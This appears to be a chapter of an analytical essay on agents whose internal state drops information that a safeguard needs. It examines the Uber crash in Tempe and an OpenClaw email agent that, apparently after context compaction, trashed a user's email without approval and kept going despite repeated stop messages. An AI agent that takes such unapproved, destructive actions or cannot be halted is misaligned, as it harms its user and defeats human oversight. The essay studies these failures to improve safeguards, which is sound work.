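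This approach has the same weakness as the abstractions that preserve only reward. The search measures success and length, but not safety. If a rule about how to do the task doesn't affect success, a program that discards it passes the test and scores better for being shorter. Chittepu and colleagues keep the original task instruction outside the state, which protects any rules in that instruction but not rules the agent receives later.

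One advantage of a program over a summary is that it applies the same rules for updating the state in every run. A designer can read it before the agent starts work and check whether it has a place to store a new prohibition. The designer could also make the search penalise safety violations, but the training tasks would then have to include situations in which forgetting a rule leads to harm.

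## Accidents traced to a lost or reset internal state

In the compaction experiments, researchers could put a missing rule back into a summary and see whether the agent obeyed it. Accidents can't be rerun this way, but they happen in real conditions, with real safeguards around the agent. In the two cases below, an agent received information and then apparently lost it from the internal state it acted on. One is a fatal car crash that US investigators reconstructed to a fraction of a second. In the other, an email agent deleted messages against its user's instructions, and most of the evidence comes from her later posts.

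### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its automated driving system in a Volvo SUV, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

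The car had radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the system reported no sensor failures. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The system tracked her from then on, but it also had to predict where she would go.

The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally follow the lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the positions from before the change. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

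| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
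| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

Each time the software changed the woman's class, it had her current position but no record of her movement. The agent state was then the same for a person halfway across the road as for a stationary object in the same place. This is aliasing, and the software caused it, because the sensors had already measured her earlier positions.

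The resets don't fully explain the wrong predictions. The software kept the woman classified as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave it about a second of history, and it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk, which the NTSB gives as one reason it never classified her as a pedestrian. A longer history might have outweighed the wrong goal, but there is no way to tell from the records.

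### Why the car did not brake in time

Automatic braking relied on the predicted path, so it could not respond to a collision the software did not predict. The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the woman required harder braking than Uber's settings allowed.

The system next suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. It gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. When the second ended, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard when that would only make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

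The delay probably mattered less than the late prediction. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Under these limits, braking without the delay would have reduced the speed at impact only to about 35 mph. A full stop from 44.6 mph would have taken about 42 metres. The car was about 46 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would have been just early enough for the car to stop.

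Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians and did not depend on Uber's predictions, but Uber's design switched it off during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

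The operator, the remaining safeguard, looked down about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected the woman, and looked up again about 1 second before impact. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB found that she would have had a clear view of the woman from 5.6 seconds before impact, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

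The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It addressed the software's inability to classify the woman and predict her path in a separate finding about risks that Uber had not adequately managed. The lost tracking history was therefore not the sole cause of the crash.

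### Uber's changes after the crash

Uber stopped its road tests the next day and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Each car carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

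Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the road, and braked early enough to prevent the crash. This result does not isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history. If the software classified her correctly and kept that classification, it had no change of class to recover from. A simulation that changed only the reset rule would have better tested how much the lost history mattered.

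### The deleted inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that manages its user's email, calendars and other accounts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran it on a Mac mini at home and sent it instructions from her phone. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks before she gave it access to her real one.

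Yue asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). She says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. If so, the weeks of success revealed little about this risk, because the small inbox had probably never filled the context window.

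A screenshot that Willison describes shows the agent preparing to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its "keep list". Yue sent four messages in about three minutes:

- At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on.
- At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that".
- At 6:02 she wrote "Stop don't do anything".
- At 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent continued. She ended the deletions by running to the Mac mini and killing its processes.

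### Why the stop messages failed

Compaction could explain why the agent began deleting email without approval, but it does not readily explain why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop. OpenClaw's code and documentation suggest two other reasons.

One is that OpenClaw did not recognise the messages as stop commands. It compares each incoming message with a list of commands that abort the current task. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the old list contained only "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", alongside a separate "/stop" command, and that the whole message had to match. None of Yue's messages did, although a commenter quoted by PC Gamer pointed out that "stop" alone would have worked.

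The other possible reason is that the language model had not yet received Yue's objections. OpenClaw's January documentation, *Command Queue* (2026), explains that by default OpenClaw held ordinary messages until the current run ended and then delivered them together. If Yue used this setting, the model could not have read her objections while it was still deleting email. The queue was meant to prevent several expensive commands from running at once and interfering with each other.

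The developers soon changed the list. Version 2026.2.24 came out on 25 February, two days after Willison's post, and its release notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of a message that now works (OpenClaw, 2026). The current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* includes all three of Yue's stop messages, which strongly suggests that the developers were responding to her case.

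OpenClaw later began passing new ordinary messages to the model during a run by default, according to Realvco's *v2026.4.29* (2026), a summary of the 29 April release. The model receives them only between certain steps. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* therefore warns that asking the agent in ordinary language to stop does not confirm that it has stopped, whereas OpenClaw handles a recognised stop command separately and reports the outcome.

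### Was the instruction lost?

Neither the code nor the documentation shows what the agent's summary contained. A later exchange does not disprove Yue's explanation, though it seems to contradict it. According to The Daily Star, she reminded the agent that she had told it not to act without approval and asked whether it remembered. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Because her question had just restated the rule, the agent could have given this answer without any record of the original instruction.

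The agent may instead have kept the instruction but disobeyed it. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, however, the instruction was missing from the summary in nearly all the sessions where the agent deleted email. That makes Yue's explanation plausible, although the model she used may lose instructions less often than the one in the experiment.

A third possibility is that compaction changed the task. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue asked it to check this one too. A summary could have merged the two requests into one task of clearing out old email, and so dropped the distinction between an inbox the agent could change and one it could only make suggestions about.

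Reading the summary could settle much of this. OpenClaw's documentation mentions transcripts that users can open to review complete turns, so the evidence may have been on Yue's computer. Her explanation would be wrong if the summary contained the instruction and much more likely if it didn't, though the agent might still have acted without approval for some other reason.

According to Tom's Hardware, the agent afterward wrote the approval rule into its memory file, whose contents survive compaction. MyClaw's *Peter Boosts Memory Plugin* reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, also pointed users to an experimental plugin that stores every message in a database, so the agent can search for details missing from its summary. Both measures let the agent recover a lost instruction, but neither forces it to look up the instruction or obey it. A more direct safeguard would be to deny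 the agent permission to delete email until the user approves a specific list.

### The same weakness in two systems

| | Tempe crash | Inbox deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Information received | The woman's positions from 5.6 seconds before impact | The instruction to wait for approval |
| What the agent state kept | Her current position and class, with no history from before the last change of class | The task without the instruction, by Yue's account |
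| Safeguard that relied on this state | Automatic braking | Asking before deleting |
| Safeguards outside this state | Volvo's braking system, which was off, and the operator, who was looking down | Stop commands, which did not match her messages, and killing the processes, which worked |

In both cases, a component built for another purpose apparently discarded information that a safeguard needed. Uber's classifier was meant to identify objects, and clearing an object's history when its class changed could be a sensible precaution if the software might have confused two objects. Compaction is meant to save space. Neither process checked whether a safeguard still needed the information it removed.

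The losses differed in how easily the agent could recover. Uber's sensors kept measuring the woman's position, so the software could start a new track after every reset, although each new track took time to build. Yue gave her instruction only once, so after compaction the agent would have had to find it in an older record or ask her again. It would have had no reason to do either if the summary did not mention the instruction.

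### Limits of accident evidence

Two accidents cannot show how often a lost internal state causes harm. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. The software may have reset many tracks without consequence. To estimate the risk, investigators would need to know how often resets happened on uneventful trips as well as before collisions. Estimating the risk for OpenClaw would likewise require counting harmless compactions, which users have little reason to report.

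Both accidents also had several causes, and changing any one of them might have prevented much of the harm. An attentive operator might have saved the woman in Tempe even if the software had kept losing her track. Yue could probably have stopped the deletions earlier by sending the word "stop", whether or not the agent remembered her instruction. The internal state still matters, but these alternatives make it hard to say how much of the harm it caused.

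The evidence about the inbox is especially limited. Fortune (2026) and other outlets retold Yue's posts, so their articles are not independent confirmation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists a single press report and describes an attempt to delete email. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, describes the deletion of hundreds of messages. The agent's apology also mentions hundreds, but that figure includes both trashed and archived messages.

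The Tempe investigation could go further because the car had recorded its classifications and predicted paths. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but she becomes visible in the video from its forward-facing cameras only about 2 seconds before. From the video alone, investigators might have concluded that the car detected her too late.
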